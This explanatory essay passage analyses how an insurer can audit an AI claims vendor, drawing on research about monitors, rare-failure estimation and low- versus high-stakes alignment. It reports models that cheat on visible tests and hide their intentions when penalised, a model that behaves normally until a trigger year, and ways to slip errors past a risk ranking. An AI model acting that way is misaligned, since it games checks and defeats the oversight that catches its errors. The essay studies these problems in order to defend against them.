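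Experiments give mixed support for the idea that penalising detected cheating makes AI models behave better. Hochberg cites one in which a model penalised for detected cheating eventually stopped revealing its intentions but continued to cheat. He also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which programming models had to pass visible tests while the researchers held back others. Large gaps between scores on the visible and held-back tests, a sign that the model had only learned to pass the visible ones, became less common as penalties rose, falling from 21 of 29 runs without a penalty to 13 of 90 with the highest one. Hochberg acknowledges that these runs don't show an increase in concealment.

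The runs show that a good score from a monitor can mislead. Of 119 runs in which the monitor detected little sign of deception, 75 had a gap of more than ten percentage points between scores on the visible tests and on the full set. Hochberg recommends comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one not used in training. If the training monitor catches 30% of hidden cheating and the independent one catches 70%, and the model hides cheating on 10% of tasks, the share of tasks flagged by the independent monitor will be four percentage points higher. The comparison assumes that the monitors differ only in how well they catch hidden cheating.

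The insurer's re-checks can serve as that independent monitor, but only while the vendor doesn't train its model on them. If the vendor uses each month's findings to penalise the model, the model may learn to avoid the errors that this checker recognises and keep making others. The insurer wants the vendor to learn from its mistakes, so it can't keep all the findings secret. It could instead ask a different expert, who looks for different signs, to judge part of the sample, and it could keep those verdicts out of the training data.

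### Rewarding honest reports of failure

Hochberg recommends making honesty more advantageous when the task can't be done, as do Gans and Holden. In Hochberg's model, the developer can repair the flaw that lets cheating earn a reward, so that hiding it no longer brings any benefit. The developer can also reward the AI for reporting that a task is unsolvable. After the July incident, OpenAI announced such a reward for models that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

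A reward for giving up encourages the model to give up too often, so the developer has to check some of the reports. Suppose the model earns 0.9 points for reporting that a task is unsolvable, unless a check finds that the task was solvable. The other payoffs are the same as before. The model's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the task is to be unsolvable.

| Share of reports checked | Works honestly if the chance is | Hides cheating if the chance is | Reports failure if the chance is |
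|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 8% | never | above 8% |
| 44% | below 25% | never | above 25% |
| 80% | below 25% | 25% to 58% | above 58% |

With few checks, the model reports failure on many tasks it could have solved, but with many checks, an honest report becomes risky when the model is unsure, and hidden cheating again brings more reward. The best checking rate in this example is about 44%, but calculating it requires the monitor's detection rate for hidden cheating, which the developer usually doesn't know. The timing of the reward also matters. In some of Hochberg's simulations, honest reports often failed to replace hidden cheating when the developer introduced the reward and the penalty together. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

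The insurer can do the equivalent by paying for claims that the vendor returns undecided because the file is incomplete or the policy is unclear. A vendor that earns $2 for a decision and nothing for a returned claim has a reason to guess, but if it earns $2 either way, it has a reason to return anything difficult. The insurer could pay $1.80 for each returned claim, re-check a random share of them, and pay nothing for any it finds the vendor could have decided.

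The insurer shouldn't let the vendor's reports determine which claims it checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a similar problem with models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the auditor allocates checks by how important the model says each factor was, a model that reports no important factors avoids the checks. A bonus for each reported factor removes the incentive to report none, but it also rewards the model for listing factors that had no influence. Similarly, if the insurer re-checked only the claims that the vendor returned, the vendor would learn to return fewer and guess more. The insurer also needs to check a random sample of the claims that the vendor decided without raising any doubts.

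## What random checks miss when errors are rare but severe

A random audit will almost never catch a severe error, even if the vendor is honest, returns the claims it is unsure about and never learns which claims the insurer will check. In the claims example, the vendor makes one severe error in every 100,000 claims, and each costs $1 million. That averages $10 a claim, compared with $1 for ordinary errors. Severe errors therefore cause about 91% of the insurer's losses, but a monthly sample of 200 claims has only a 0.2% chance of containing one.

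### Fifty severe errors before the first discovery

At a 2% audit rate, each severe error has a 2% chance of landing in the sample. Even with a perfect checker, the insurer's audits take an average of 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to catch one. By then the vendor has made about 50 severe errors, at a cost of $50 million. The insurer would probably learn of the problem much earlier, from a lawsuit or a hospital.

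Showing that severe errors are rare takes even longer. By the zero-error formula, the insurer needs about 300,000 re-checks without a severe error to bound their rate at 1 in 100,000. At 200 a month, that takes 125 years and costs $4.5 million. Even if the insurer re-checked every claim, reaching 300,000 would take two and a half years. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, those 300,000 claims would contain three severe errors on average, so the insurer would be likely to find none only if the vendor's rate were much lower.

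An AI checker at 20 cents a claim could read 300,000 claims for $60,000, but automated review can still miss very rare failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's replays of real conversations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not turn up in a million replays. A clean result is also weak evidence unless the checker would recognise a severe error, and human checkers tend to miss errors they rarely see.

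### Why a bound on the error rate does not bound the loss

Suppose the insurer is choosing between two vendors on the basis of a random sample from each.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, costing $100 each | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Severe errors, costing $1 million each | none | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average errors in a sample of 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Average loss per claim | $1 | $100.50 |

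Vendor B costs the insurer a hundred times as much, but it will usually look better because its sample has only a 2% chance of including a severe error. The insurer has measured how often the vendors are wrong, which doesn't predict losses well when one error can cost as much as 10,000 others.

Estimating the average loss directly doesn't solve the problem. In the original claims example, 499 out of 500 samples contain no severe error, and from each of these the insurer estimates an average loss of about $1 a claim. The other sample contains one severe error, which raises the estimate to about $5,000. The estimates average to the correct $11, but no single month's estimate is close to it.

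To bound the average loss per claim, the insurer has to multiply the upper bound on the error rate by the most that one error could cost. After 200 clean re-checks, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%, so if one error could cost $1 million, the bound on the average loss is $15,000 a claim. This bound is valid but useless for a service that costs $2. If the insurer could limit the loss from any one decision to $1,000, the same sample would bound the average loss at $15 a claim. Limiting the loss from each decision may therefore be worth more than a larger sample.

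### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when aircraft makers began to rely on software to keep people safe. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

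Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which testers fix each bug they find, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the trend until it reaches the target. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

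Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. An AI vendor is closer to this case than an aircraft is, since its model could process 300,000 old claims quickly. But they add that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes far longer than running the program. The insurer does this checking in its $15 re-check.

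*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that driverless cars would have to cover millions, if not billions, of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. American drivers were involved in about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so by the zero-error formula, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock called for new methods of testing safety and for rules that could adapt as evidence came in.

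### Accidents and deliberate acts

The calculations so far assume that severe errors occur at a steady rate, but that rate can change abruptly. If the vendor's model fails only on claims for a new gene therapy, severe errors may rise from one in 100,000 claims this year to one in 1,000 after more hospitals adopt the treatment. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare for random sampling to detect are worth studying partly because a change in conditions can make them common.

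A deliberate act is worse, because whoever commits it can choose the moment. Suppose an employee of the vendor takes a $100,000 bribe to approve one fraudulent claim for $1 million. At an audit rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%, the audit has a 1.6% chance of exposing the fraud. To deter it, the penalty would have to be 62.5 times the bribe (1 / 0.016), or $6.25 million, which is far above a typical liability cap. With the example's cap of $240,000, the audit would deter only frauds that gain the employee up to $3,840.

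The insurer could deter a systematic shortcut much more cheaply by pooling evidence from many claims. A single fraud or accidental severe error leaves no pattern across claims, though the accidental error is not timed to avoid the audit.

An AI model might also behave well until a particular moment. Hilton gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every random check before then would find nothing. Hilton thinks methods that examine a model's internal workings are more promising for this problem than methods that examine only its answers. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes work on estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure without running the model on specific inputs. The experiments Hilton presented used very small language models, so clients can't yet rely on such methods when buying a commercial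 service.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes situations in which people can correct an AI system in time from those in which they can't. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system handles a new kind of case badly, people can retrain it before the losses add up to much.

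Most of the insurer's work fits this description. If the vendor starts to misread dental claims, the insurer loses $100 at a time, finds some of the errors in its next sample and has the vendor fix the model. The insurer doesn't have to see every mistake, because the same mistake keeps coming back.

Christiano states the condition more exactly with three quantities. The largest difference that one decision can make is ρ, the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one is *k*, and the total number of decisions is *T*. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as its users want, to grow no faster than

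ρ × *k* × √*T*

When the number of decisions quadruples, this limit doubles, so the limit on the shortfall per decision halves. But the limit is useful only if ρ × *k*, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

For the insurer, *k* is about 10,000 claims, or a month's work. With ordinary errors, ρ × *k* is $1 million, a loss that would occur only if every claim that month were wrong. With severe errors, it is $10 billion. Faster audits reduce *k*, but even an insurer that could correct the model after every claim could still lose $1 million on a single decision.

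The mathematical guarantee behind the formula holds only for learning problems with a convex (bowl-shaped) error surface, which neural networks don't have. Christiano thinks a similar result should hold for neural networks in practice, but he offers heuristic reasons rather than a proof.

A situation can also be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world in which every big change happens in small steps over thousands of days, and AI systems still cause great harm because people can't understand the steps. In the same way, if every refusal of a certain treatment is wrong but looks reasonable, the insurer may approve the same mistake for years.

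Another objection is that the distinction between low and high stakes sets aside the harder half of the problem. One commenter on *Low stakes alignment* considers the low-stakes half mostly solved, and notes that accounts of AI risk now rely more on systems that deceive people and then act abruptly and irreversibly. Christiano started with low stakes because researchers knew how to define that half but did not yet know quite how to formulate the other.

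The client also has to know which situation it is in, and a job can change without anyone deciding that it should. An AI agent that only fills in claim forms does low-stakes work. If someone gives it a password to the payment system so it can look up past claims, its worst possible action may become far more expensive, even though its ordinary work and measured error rate stay the same.

### When the check comes too late

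The insurer usually re-checks claims at the end of the month. If it finds that the vendor overpaid a hospital by $100, it can ask for the money back. But if the vendor wrongly refused urgent surgery on the third of the month, the patient may already have suffered permanent harm by the time the insurer finds the error. Finding it may still help prevent later errors.

AI agents can take many actions that cause severe harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting a company's live database, leaking sensitive data and carrying out an irreversible financial transaction. A check can prevent harm from actions like these only if it happens before the agent acts.

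Checking in advance delays the work, and if the client draws a random sample before the work is finished, the selection can leak. Checking every irreversible action avoids leaks because there is no sample to draw. The insurer could let the vendor approve surgery automatically but require a doctor to confirm every refusal before it takes effect, which would delay only the decisions that could do lasting harm.

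Sometimes the client can make an action reversible instead. If payments above $50,000 wait three days before leaving the insurer's account, a check on the second day can still stop a fraudulent one. Similarly, a backup lets the client restore deleted files. Neither measure helps with leaked data, because the client can't take it back from the people who received it.

### Checking the riskiest claims

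Suppose the insurer now checks claims before they take effect. Re-checking a random claim saves an average of 80 cents in ordinary errors and 0.8 × $10, or $8, in severe ones. The total, $8.80, is still less than the $15 cost of the re-check. A re-check pays for itself only if the claim has more than about a 1 in 56,000 chance of a severe error.

Most severe errors will probably involve large sums, urgent treatment or unusual drugs, and the insurer can use such features to rank claims by risk. Suppose the riskiest 1%, or 100 claims a month, contain 90% of the severe errors. Each of these claims then has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of containing a severe error, and re-checking it saves about $720 on average.

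The insurer can still do 200 re-checks but use 100 on these 100 claims and 100 on a random sample of the others. The first group catches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all severe errors, and the second adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Choosing all 200 at random would catch 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%. Both approaches cost $3,000, but targeting these claims raises the average saving on severe errors from $1,600 a month to about $72,000.

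The insurer gives up some precision about ordinary errors. If it finds one error in the 100 randomly chosen claims, the upper bound for the remaining claims is 4.7%, compared with 3.1% for two errors in 200. That seems acceptable, since ordinary errors cause only a tenth as much loss.

The improvement depends heavily on how accurately the insurer ranks risk. The table shows results for the same 200 re-checks as the share of severe errors in the group the insurer considers riskiest changes.

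| Severe errors in the group checked in full | Severe errors caught |
|---|---|
| 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 1% (the ranking is no better than chance) | 1.6% |
| None | 0.8% |

A ranking no better than chance does as well as 200 random checks, so the insurer risks little by trying one. The case in the last row is the dangerous one, and a vendor that knows the ranking can cause it. An employee who wants to approve a fraudulent claim will choose one outside the group, or split a large payment into several small ones. The chance of exposure then falls to 0.8%, and the penalty needed to deter the fraud rises from 62.5 to about 124 times the gain.

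The ranking therefore shouldn't rely on the vendor's own labels. The insurer should take the urgency from the hospital's request and the amount from the original bill. It can also add up payments to the same recipient before applying a threshold. Keeping the exact ranking secret helps, but a vendor may work it out by seeing which claims come back with corrections.

The random half of the audit is very unlikely to reveal that the ranking is wrong. Even if 90% of severe errors fell outside the group, a month's 100 random checks would include one of them less than once in a thousand months. Severe errors discovered in other ways, such as through lawsuits, are much more informative. If the ranking captures 90% of severe errors, only about one in ten of these lawsuits should involve a claim outside the group. The chance of two in a row would be 1%, so after the second the insurer should stop trusting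 the ranking.

### Sampling in proportion to value

A ranking with a sharp cut-off treats the 100th claim very differently from the 101st. Monetary unit sampling avoids this by making a claim's chance of selection proportional to its value. Suppose the month's claims add up to $20 million and the insurer wants 200 re-checks. It picks a random dollar within the first $100,000 and every 100,000th dollar after that, then re-checks the claims those dollars belong to. A $500 claim has a 0.5% chance of selection, a $50,000 claim has a 50% chance, and any claim of $100,000 or more is certain to be selected.

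This method also bounds the loss directly. If the insurer samples 200 dollars, re-checks the claims behind them and finds no errors, at most about 1.5% of the dollars are wrong, or $300,000 for the month. A simple random sample of 200 claims with no errors gives a bound of about $150 million, because any claim might be wrong by $1 million.

The bound assumes that an error can't cost more than the claim's recorded value. That is true of overpayments, but wrongly refusing a $3,000 operation might lead to $1 million in damages, and the claim has only a 3% chance of selection. If the insurer weighted claims by the amount paid, it would never select a refusal, because it pays nothing on a refused claim. It should therefore weight each claim by the most that a wrong decision could cost. No ledger records that figure, so the insurer has to estimate it, and the reliability of the bound depends on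 the accuracy of the estimate.

The insurer may prefer to check every claim, rather than a sample, where an error could cost the most. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for auditors of listed companies, defines audit sampling as examining less than 100% of the items in a class, so examining every claim above $100,000 is not sampling. The insurer can draw a conclusion about those claims without statistics, as long as the checker recognises the errors.

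### Making failures more common in tests

All these methods wait for the vendor's model to fail on a real claim. Researchers have also tried to estimate rare failures by making a model fail more often and then correcting for the change, a technique called *importance sampling*. It extends the inverse-probability weights that correct for unequal audit rates. If a certain bad answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance in the real model and a 1 in 10 chance in the altered one, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. In general,

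estimated failure rate = average of (failure × probability in the real model / probability in the altered model)

where *failure* is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why single answers are misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

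To estimate the rate of rare harmful answers from fewer samples, researchers compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference to its activity as it wrote, which pushed it towards harmful answers. After reweighting the results to correct for this push, they matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one request is of little use for predicting the rate for a similar one.

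Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of even rarer events by adjusting the model's parameters. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models. In their most easily verified tests, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

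Importance sampling can give a misleading estimate of the failure rate when the altered model makes only some kinds of failure more common. Suppose the real model fails in one way once in a million answers and in another way nine times in a million. The altered model produces the first failure 10% of the time but the second no more often than before. A test of 500 answers will nearly always put the total failure rate near one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. In about one test in 220, the second failure will turn up and the estimate will jump to 0.2%. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, and a tester who gets the usual low estimate can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

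A client can't easily use either method, because both require access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and periodically shifts sampling toward the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model produces rare, extreme answers, using only prompts and the model's answers to them. The method breaks a rare event into less rare steps. If 10% of answers are long, 10% of those are very long, and 10% of those are extremely long, then 0.1% of all answers are extremely long. At each step, the researchers generate new prompts similar to those that produced the worst answers so far. They used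 as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers.

The method needs a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the failure, such as the size of an overpayment, rather than a verdict of right or wrong. Eshra and colleagues also generate their prompts artificially and warn that the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. An insurer could use such a test to compare two vendors' models, but not to predict how many severe errors either would make next year.

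### Forecasting from near misses

For driverless cars, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested the simpler approach of counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from killing anyone. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, estimated that a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

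The insurer could estimate its severe errors from its ordinary ones in the same way. In the claims example, the vendor makes 1,000 ordinary errors for every severe one. If that ratio holds, an upper bound of 3.1% on ordinary errors implies at most about 3 severe errors in 100,000 claims. But the ratio is specific to one model doing one kind of work. Vendor B, in the earlier comparison, made only 50 ordinary errors for every severe one, so using the 1,000-to-1 ratio would have led the insurer to underestimate Vendor B's severe errors twentyfold.

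Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a version for language models. Instead of asking whether a model fails on a test query, they measure the probability *p* that it fails, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value tends to fall in a straight line as that value rises. One method fits this line to the ten highest test scores and extends it to the much larger number of queries expected in use.

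Suppose the vendor reruns 1,000 test claims many times each. The tenth-riskiest claim goes wrong once in 10,000 runs (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of claims grows tenfold.

| Number of claims | Chance of a severe error on the riskiest one | Source |
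|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |

The vendor can see where the risk is heading even if none of the test claims went wrong on its first run. However, measuring such small probabilities takes many runs, and something has to judge every answer. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by calculating the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes a single run. They also suggest using importance sampling to reduce this work.

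The tests of these forecasts used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and Claude models that are now old. When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for an insurer, since it could be the difference between one severe error a year and about one a month.

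*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this method predicts when failures will start to appear as use grows, while importance sampling estimates the probability of a particular event. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and later queries from the same source, and left open what happens when the sources differ.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be badly wrong even when the source is the same. They measured the probability that a model's answer to a real prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

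Forecasts of rare errors can fail because some kinds of input are rare. If one claim in 5,000 involves an organ transplant, a test of 1,000 claims will probably include none. A straight line fitted to the test results then describes only the other claims, while a month of real work contains two transplant claims. If the model's results on common claims carry no information about how it handles transplants, no forecast based on those results can predict its errors on transplant claims.

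Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores follow the line more closely. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. A vendor would have to do that training, but the insurer can deliberately add transplants and other rare claims to the test and forecast each type separately, though only for the types of claim it has thought of.
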